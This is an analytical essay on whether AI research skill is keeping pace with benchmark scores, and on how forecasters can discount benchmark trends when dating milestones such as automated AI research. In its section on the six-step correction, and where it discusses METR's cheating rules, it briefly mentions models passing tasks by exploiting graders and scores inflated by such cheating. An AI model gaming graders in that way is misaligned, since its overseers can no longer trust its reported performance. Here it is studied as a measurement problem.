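*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the strongest evidence that research skill is catching up. It divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures the last two. Each of its eight tasks is a fixed research problem from AI development, on which a model runs one experiment after another. The model's taste multiplier is the computing power an expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing power the model needs. A model that matches the expert with half the computing power has a multiplier of two.

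At least two human experts attempted each task, 24 in all, and the best attempt served as the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. In a year, it would grow 1.8-fold at the old rate and 16-fold at the new one, or between 5-fold and 130-fold across the interval.

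The older rate fits a growth gap, because Kwa and colleagues measured a seven-month doubling time for coding horizons over a similar period. The newer rate is at least as fast as a four-month doubling of the horizon, so it doesn't fit a gap. This comparison is only suggestive, because doubling task length and halving an experiment's compute aren't equal amounts of progress. The newer rate also covers less than a year and only eight tasks.

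Jaffe and Sherburn measure something that is still close to what developers can train. The model is given a problem and a score for its progress, so it can learn from each result whether its last idea worked. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score, so they had to decide for themselves whether a failed experiment had refuted a hypothesis or was just too small.

Ryan Greenblatt's earlier experience suggests the opposite. In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, he describes automating small AI safety projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His system completed parts of straightforward projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The largest obstacle was the agents' poor judgement: they made somewhat bad choices or thought something was good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do a project far more thoroughly than necessary, which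 added a lot of low-value work.

Greenblatt also gave the agents a hard problem in AI development whose result a program could easily check. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were weak at finding good ideas and at deciding which ones were worth pursuing, and they mostly made small adjustments. Because a program could check the result, the lack of a reward signal can't fully explain these weaknesses. Greenblatt was the only judge, and he hasn't named the task.

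Greenblatt thought in April that AI systems were at least several years from using expensive experiments as efficiently as the best human experts. TasteVal's newer trend is hard to reconcile with progress that slow, at least on problems with a score. Greenblatt also thinks that much AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up that progress a lot. If he is right, weak judgement limits AI research less than the rejected papers suggest.

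### Choosing which experiments to run

Few tests let a model choose the question. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each result would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the experiments by how much they deserved to be run. Separate agents then ran nearly all of the 415 proposals, including those ranked last. A program could check whether a result passed its threshold, but three language models had to judge whether the experiment was sound and worth doing.

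The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. Most proposals tested or extended the paper, and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the first idea in all eight runs of the four larger models was to check an argument in the paper's appendix.

The models were worse at choosing among their proposals than at making them. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But this was only 3 percentage points better than taking the experiment the model had written first (interval −8 to 15 points). Models tended to write obvious experiments first and then rank them highly.

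The models' predictions were more useful. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. They scored 0.192, while predicting the usual success rate every time would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the proposals, so designing the experiments hadn't measurably improved the forecasts. Kanke had no human researchers to compare the models with, and two of the three judges were also contestants.

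For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed. Other researchers would pick the higher-scoring proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, although both are strong at agentic work such as coding.

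This is the sharpest contrast so far between coding scores and judgement, but the benchmark is so small that the interval for each model is about 10 points either way, too wide to show whether newer models are improving. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, choosing correctly 69% of the time. That implies it chose correctly on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where Baig and colleagues suspect that models pay too much attention to how directly a proposal answers the question.

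Agreement with experts is also an uncertain measure of good judgement. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Kanke describes earlier work in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ideas, but this advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. A program can check whether a model's choice matches the experts' preference, but not whether the preferred project would have succeeded.

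Language models can also be too generous when judging research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 1,099 proposals based on conference submissions, using reviewers' soundness scores. According to Kanke, the models tested were strongly biased towards approval. This bias is the opposite of what a researcher needs when deciding which experiments to leave out.

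### Where automated research already works

Agents do much better when they can test their ideas quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic had agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception and excessive flattery. The agents proposed their own training methods and data. Public benchmarks measured the results, and the model had to keep most of its general ability.

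The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. Designing a method and deciding what to try next are parts of research skill, so this is evidence against the view that agents can only write code.

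This seems to conflict with Baig and colleagues' finding that models often failed to recognise the proposals that experienced researchers preferred. Both can be true because the agents working on bad behaviour didn't have to pick good ideas in advance. They could try many and keep those that raised the scores. Testing many ideas can replace some of the judgement a researcher would otherwise need, but only for problems that somebody has already turned into a benchmark.

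Mathematics is an even better test of research skill. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program verify every step. A new proof can require ideas that no person has had, so many correct ones would be hard to explain as practice on familiar tasks. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Verification also doesn't show which theorems matter, and there is no equivalent of a formal proof for an AI experiment with noisy results.

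### Developers' measurements of their own research

If agents were already strong at all parts of research, one might expect AI companies to be progressing much faster. Anthropic reports that its models' best speed-up on one gradeable task, making training code run faster, rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. Yet it has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

This doesn't prove that the models have weak research skill. Suppose a model speeds up a share f of all research work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

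1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If half of the work went 52 times faster, research overall would go only 1.96 times faster. The other half could be decisions that models make badly, but it could also be waiting for experiments to finish, which even a perfect researcher with the same computers would have to do. The 52x figure measures how fast the code runs, and a single good optimisation can multiply that speed without a similar increase in skill.

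Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and outsiders can't check them. The index measures how much work people hand over to Claude. That amount can grow because the models improve, staff trust them more, or the company takes on more work that suits the models.

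OpenAI said in September 2026 that, again by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. Over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real internal research tasks as flat. His reading and Anthropic's rising index can both be right, because he is describing success on research tasks, while the index measures how much work Anthropic delegates.

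In early 2026, METR assessed how four leading AI companies used agents internally. According to Kanke, it saw no sign that these companies left decisions about research priorities or budgets to agents. Companies may have good reasons to have people make those decisions even if a model could make them well.

### Research benchmarks as training targets

Tests of research can lose their value in the same way as coding benchmarks. Barber and Denain found that training a small language model quickly is already a training target. Kirgis and colleagues list a project in which agents beat the human record on such a task. A forecaster should therefore treat that result like a high coding score.

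Lee and colleagues offer their 15 projects as a testbed for training better agents, and have released the code and data. The scientists' conditions serve as a detailed scoring guide, so a developer could give an agent partial credit for each one it meets. This could teach agents to keep honest records and finish what they planned, but it could also teach them to satisfy GPT-6 Astra or whichever model does the grading. Later scores on these projects will therefore be harder to interpret than the first ones.

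The same risk applies to AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that reliably recognised good research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers in their study mostly rejected the agents' drafts, as the human experts did. But both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewers would recognise good research.

Jaffe and Sherburn have kept TasteVal's tasks private, which prevents direct training on them. Developers can still build similar problems with a fixed goal and a score, and they have a strong reason to, because better use of experiments saves them computing power. Training on such problems could produce real gains in designing experiments and slower gains in choosing questions, and TasteVal's trend would not show that the two skills were improving at different rates.

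## Setting the discount on a benchmark trend

To date a milestone, such as AI systems taking over most research engineering, forecasters often extend a benchmark trend until it reaches a level they associate with that milestone. If the score runs ahead of the skill the milestone requires, the forecast date is too early. A forecaster can correct for this in six steps:

1. Name the target skill, and how reliably a model must show it.
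2. Remove passes that models earned by exploiting the grader or remembering the answer.
3. Put the score and the skill in a common unit.
4. Estimate how far the skill is behind the score today (the level gap) and how fast that distance is changing (the growth gap).
5. Recalculate the date.
6. Widen the interval around it.

For the first step, "AI that can do AI research" is too vague a target. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the automated coder, a system that an AI company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep, if it had to choose between them and using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, forecasts a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An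 automated coder mainly needs to be good at implementation, so a coding trend needs only a modest correction. A superhuman researcher also has to choose good questions and judge results, and coding scores are a much weaker guide to those skills.

The target also needs a success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, required 80% success on long programming projects and noted that METR's horizons are about five times shorter at 80% than at 50%. That is 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5), so if horizons double every four months, the stricter requirement adds about nine months before any allowance for decoupling.

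The second step needs one rule for counting cheating across the whole trend, because METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on the rule used.

### Why doublings work better than percentage points

A percentage score depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Suppose a new model can do two-hour tasks, while its predecessor could do only one-hour tasks. The score might rise by 60 points if 60 of the benchmark's 100 tasks take between one and two hours, but by only five points if five of them do. The model has improved by the same amount in both cases, so the size of a jump and the slope of the curve are weak evidence of how fast ability is growing.

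Comparing a coding score with a research score is even harder. If a model scores 80% on a coding benchmark and 50% on a research benchmark, its research skill could be years behind its coding skill, or the research benchmark could have more hard tasks.

A time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, a unit that exists outside the benchmark. A skill with half the horizon of another is one doubling behind, whether the horizons are minutes or weeks. If both horizons keep doubling at the same steady rate, a gap of one doubling is always the same delay.

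Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The human completion times used to measure horizons also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the same small set of tasks, because the staff already knew the code. The difference should be smaller on a month-long project, where a newcomer has time to learn the code.

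Many research skills have no measured horizon. For these, a forecaster can express the gap as a lag in months, as Jurkovic did for "messy" tasks, which resemble real work more closely than most benchmark items. He took the best success rate any model had reached on METR's messier tasks and looked up when models had first passed that rate on the tidier ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks under an hour and seven months for longer tasks, which he considered more representative.

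At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured, those lags correspond to gaps of about 4.4 and 2. These gaps probably understate the distance to real research, because a program could score even the messier tasks.

### Current doubling times

METR's original seven-month estimate covers 2019 to 2025 as a whole, and growth has since been faster. METR had suspected a speed-up from 2024 but had only six models to go on. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR confirmed the speed-up with Time Horizon 1.1, an update that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

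| What doubles | Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | Kwa and colleagues |
| METR's 50% horizon | Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days (2.9 months) | METR |
| METR's 50% horizon | During 2025 | About 3.5 months | Greenblatt, for Redwood Research |
| METR's horizon, as forecasters judged it | April 2026 | 4 and 4.5 months | AI Futures Project |
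| Extra coding speed from using AI | August 2026 | 5 months | Lifland and colleagues |

The last row measures how much faster engineers work with AI than without it, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The shorter horizon figures come from brief periods, so one unusually strong model can change the slope. Four months is a reasonable central estimate for the horizon, with a range of about three to five.

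A forecaster should also avoid choosing whichever period supports a favoured date. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months and 17-fold if they double every 89 days, so the choice of period can affect the forecast more than the whole allowance for decoupling.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a benchmark horizon of 10 hours, the horizon doubles every four months, and the milestone requires 320 hours, or about two working months. The milestone is five doublings away, so a naive extrapolation puts it 20 months away.

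Now suppose the model's horizon on the target skill is only half as long. It needs one more doubling, which makes the wait 24 months. If the horizon is a third as long, it needs 1.6 more doublings (log₂ 3), and the wait is about 26 months. Both results assume that the skill grows as fast as the score from now on. The general formula also allows the gap to grow:

wait = (n + log₂ g) / (1/D − 1/G)

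Here n is the number of doublings the score still needs to reach the milestone, and g is the current level gap, expressed as a factor. D is the score's doubling time, and G is the gap's doubling time. If the gap stays constant, 1/G is zero.

| Gap today | What happens to the gap | Skill doubles every | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at zero | 4 months | 20 months |
| Factor of 2 | Stays constant | 4 months | 24 months |
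| Factor of 3 | Stays constant | 4 months | 26 months |
| Factor of 2 | Doubles every two years | 4.8 months | 29 months |
| Factor of 2 | Doubles every year | 6 months | 36 months |
| Factor of 2 | Doubles every six months | 12 months | 72 months |

In the fifth row, the score doubles three times a year and the gap doubles once, so the skill doubles twice. The six doublings of skill take six months each, or 36 months in total. By then the gap has grown from 2 to 16, and the benchmark horizon is 16 times as long as the milestone seemed to require.

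Raising the level gap from 2 to 3 adds about two months, but letting a gap of 2 double every year adds 12 months. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work more on whether the gap is growing than on its exact size today.

### Estimating the level gap

The factors of 2 and 3 come from Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, where he estimates how much shorter models' time horizon is on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's suite. This is the most relevant estimate for a forecast about research engineering, because it concerns the work that AI companies do. But it is one person's judgement, without published data, and much of that work is ordinary engineering. The gap for choosing research questions could be much larger.

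The right factor also depends on which benchmark the trend is built from. Greenblatt estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. If so, horizons on a trend built from such tasks would be 40 to 60 times longer than on companies' internal tasks. At a four-month doubling time, internal tasks would lag that trend by 21 to 24 months, compared with 4 to 6 months for a trend built from METR's suite.

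In 2025, Lifland used a much larger factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real programming work, but he required 10 years on an extended version of METR's suite. Part of the factor allowed for how METR timed people, since he assumed that the best programmers with strong incentives would be faster than the people METR timed. His 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, so the 10-year figure is little more than a guess.

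A gap estimated from current models already includes the effects of their training. If training on gradeable tasks has raised METR's time horizons above what models can do on internal tasks, Greenblatt's factor of 2 or 3 reflects that, and a further discount for narrow skill would count the same problem twice. A forecaster needs to correct further only for something the comparison left out, such as a change in how evaluators treat cheating.

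### Estimating the growth gap

To measure a growth gap, a forecaster needs estimates of the level gap on at least two dates. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the ratio between two independent estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. A real doubling over one year would then be hard to distinguish from no change.

The evidence supports a roughly constant gap as the central case. Greenblatt didn't see the gap on internal tasks growing rapidly. METR found that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, but a constant ratio between them fits its data too. In TasteVal's recent trend, the leading models' efficiency at using experiments doubles every three months, which gives no sign of a growing gap.

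The pessimistic case rests on Greenblatt's guess that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall. He thinks taste depends mostly on pretraining. Unlike the factor for internal tasks, which measures a gap, this factor compares rates of progress. If a skill's horizon grew two to three times more slowly than the benchmark's, it would double every 8 to 12 months. With a starting gap of 2, the wait in the worked example would be 48 to 72 months.

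A transfer ratio would state this assumption more precisely:

transfer ratio = gain on tasks that a program can't verify / gain on tasks that it can

If we measure both gains in doublings, a ratio of 1 means the gap stays constant. A ratio of two thirds turns a four-month doubling time on the benchmark into a six-month doubling time for the skill, as in the case where the gap doubles every year. At a ratio of one tenth, the skill would take more than three years to double.

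Nobody has the data to calculate this ratio for a leading commercial model. Developers don't publish the full list of tasks they train on, so outsiders can't tell which gains came from direct practice and which carried over. A new model also usually differs from its predecessor in pretraining, and better pretraining could raise both kinds of performance without any transfer between them. A proper test would compare two copies of the same model, with only one trained on verifiable tasks.

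The two gains also need comparable units, as the experiment by Yin and colleagues on a 4-billion-parameter model shows. Training on mathematics with an answer check raised the model's mathematics score by 8.2 points and its conversation score by 25.6 points. The conversation gain is 3.1 times the mathematics gain in raw points, but it would be absurd to conclude that training helps more with the skill it doesn't target. Dividing each gain by the points still available lowers the ratio to 0.9. Another option is to divide the conversation gain by the 56.9 points gained from training directly on chat, which gives 0.45. This last ratio is the most useful for estimating how much is lost without direct training, but it requires a suitable reward for the harder skill, and research judgement doesn't have one yet.

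### Setting the interval

A forecast that allows for decoupling should have a wider interval than the naive one, with most of the extra width on the late side. In the worked example, a constant gap of 2 gives a wait of 24 months. If that gap closes within the first year, the wait falls to 20 months, the same as the naive forecast. If it doubles each year instead, the wait rises to 36 months. If the gap doubled as fast as the score, the skill would stop improving and the model would never reach the milestone.

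Uncertainty about the benchmark trend adds to this. The wait is 15 months if the doubling time is three months and the gap soon closes, but 56 months if the doubling time is five months and a gap of 3 doubles each year. Each figure combines assumptions that push the wait in the same direction, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the two as the ends of an 80% interval without judging how likely each combination is.

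Adding up the median delay for each stage can produce a forecast that is too early. Greenblatt notes that when delays have a long upper tail, the median of their total is later than the sum of their medians. A forecaster who estimates the time to a coding milestone and then the time from there to a research milestone should therefore combine the full distributions of both delays, for example by simulating thousands of outcomes.

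The range should also extend somewhat earlier, because growth may speed up. In their 2025 model, Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40 to 45% chance to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Under that assumption, the five doublings in the worked example take 16 months instead of 20. Adding a constant gap of 3 brings the wait back to 20 months, so even this mild acceleration cancels the whole discount.

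### How forecasters have handled the gap

AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, described AI systems automating their own development during 2027. For the forecast behind it, Lifland and Jurkovic used one method, called "benchmarks and gaps", that treated the gap explicitly. They first estimated when agents would match roughly the best human performance on five of METR's eight-hour machine-learning problems. They then listed what would still separate such an agent from a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

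They estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table gives the medians.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people much longer | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
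| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The third row, where the agent gets only a vague description of what the project should deliver, is closest to the problem of gradeable tasks. To estimate this gap, Lifland and Jurkovic looked at how much agents gained from making several attempts and keeping the one with the best score, which real work rarely allows. The FutureSearch forecasters also noted that agents on METR's problems checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

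Even with this evidence, the medians ranged from 3 to 18 months, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from less than a month to 45 months. He acknowledged that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly made less practical difference than he and others expected.

Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 when he extended METR's trend and December 2028 when he added the gaps. In May 2025, he revised both models, and the medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030, respectively. Both forecasts are only about coding, since the definition of a superhuman coder leaves out ideas and priorities. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would also have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company. That guess looks optimistic given later tests in which strong coding models could barely pick the better research proposal, though those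 tests are small.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%.

Their group, the AI Futures Project, nevertheless moved its forecasts earlier in April 2026. It shortened its estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. It also cut the horizon it thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

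In August, Lifland and colleagues added a method that relies less on benchmark tasks. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is currently 2x, that an automated coder requires 20x, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation puts the automated coder in May 2028.

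Uplift avoids part of the decoupling problem. If engineers spend hours repairing a patch that passes its tests, AI saves them less time, and the measured uplift is lower. But uplift is hard to measure. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. Under Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the wait is 33 months if uplift starts at 1.2x and 13 months if it starts at 4x.

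If employees in these surveys always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, the current value is too high but the doubling time is right. Lifland and colleagues make roughly this argument for using the survey's trend despite its likely bias. The argument fails if employees have become more enthusiastic over time, or have started to count projects they would never have attempted without AI.

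The August medians for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming companies moved as fast as technically possible. Their 80% intervals ended much further apart, in April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. All three broadly agree that an early date is possible, but they disagree about how long the delay could be if the trend leaves out something important.

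Greenblatt sees a large gap but still expects rapid progress. In the same April post where he described models' taste as poor, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%. Models had completed easily checked projects that he hadn't expected them to manage yet. He took this as evidence about their general ability and how well reinforcement learning works, as well as about those tasks. He also thought this strong performance could speed up the development of later models.

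Greenblatt still thinks full automation by 2028 is unlikely. His median date was early 2031 for a weaker milestone, the point at which a leading company would be better off losing all its human researchers and programmers than going back to the AI systems of 2020. He calls his numbers unstable and says he had moved somewhat towards later dates in the week before he published them.

### Arguments for a smaller discount

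Some forecasters would reject a large discount because the trend already includes improvements in training environments. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt answered people who expected a sudden jump once developers replaced crude environments with good ones. He argued that a steady trend consists of many separate advances, and that progress would have slowed without them. The people working on one of these advances may think it is large enough to break the trend. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that had clearly raised the trend: deep learning at scale and possibly large-scale pretraining on text.

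Companies also move money and staff between kinds of improvement, so putting more effort into environments means putting less into something else that probably worked nearly as well. A forecaster therefore shouldn't raise the benchmark trend to account for better environments, or assume that the trend will collapse when one source of improvement runs out.

But this argument is about how fast scores will rise, not what they mean. Suppose environments contributed a quarter of the growth in scores in 2024 and half in 2026. Scores could still follow the same straight line, but if gains from environments carry over poorly to research, research skill would grow more slowly. The argument rules out a gap between growth in scores and growth in research skill only if the mix of improvements stays about the same, or if gains from environments carry over as well as the gains they replace.

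The discount applies to forecasts of what a model can do alone, but companies can combine a model's gradeable engineering work with people's judgement. A model might double the pace of AI research without having a good scientist's research skill, just by carrying out each scientist's ideas much faster. In Greenblatt's deliberately extreme example, AI systems do easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but are no better than today's systems at anything else. He expects AI research would still accelerate massively, probably through very different methods from those used now.

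A METR investigation published on 5 November 2026 suggests that something milder is already happening. After about 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remain in control and use the models mainly as research assistants. This is a substantial change from Anthropic's earlier report that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

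If METR is right, AI has sped up research while people still make most of the important decisions. A forecaster should therefore give separate dates for faster research and for research done without people, and apply the larger discount only to the second.

The investigation also surprised forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast among them, had put the probability of that much acceleration by November at under 4%.

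The November update now unanimously forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several simple extrapolations support dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, including one based on the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. The update was published quickly and says its modelling may contain errors, but that these probably wouldn't change the main conclusions.

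Past underestimates are a reason to widen a forecast toward earlier dates, but they don't show that the discount was the mistake. Greenblatt's largest stated error was underestimating how far ahead models would be on easily checked tasks. Someone who predicted a gap between those tasks and other work would have been right about its direction but underestimated its size. The underestimate of the overall pace of AI progress is more relevant, because correcting it would bring every milestone closer. But forecasters have also erred in the other direction, as when AI 2027 overestimated the progress that followed its publication.

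METR's result also depends partly on the kind of score that a forecaster would want to discount. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's index of benchmark results has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index measures easy-to-verify tasks and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, but that its estimate could be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further. Allowing for such problems, METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration.

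Decoupling can explain the acceleration only if it has recently worsened. If the index had always risen 50% faster than skill, it would overstate skill growth in both periods, but the ratio between the two periods' growth rates would still be 1.9. For skill to have kept growing at its old pace, about 47% of the index's current growth (0.9 / 1.9) would have to come from a new source that adds nothing to skill. A large increase in training on gradeable tasks could produce some of that, but probably not all, because the transfer experiments suggest that such training usually improves other abilities too.

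Readers can't check METR's evidence in detail, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. For now, the acceleration can justify a shorter doubling time for well-specified work, but a forecaster needs separate evidence before applying that doubling time to research judgement. A doubling time measured during 2026 already includes any speed-up from AI up to then, so only further acceleration would justify shortening it again.
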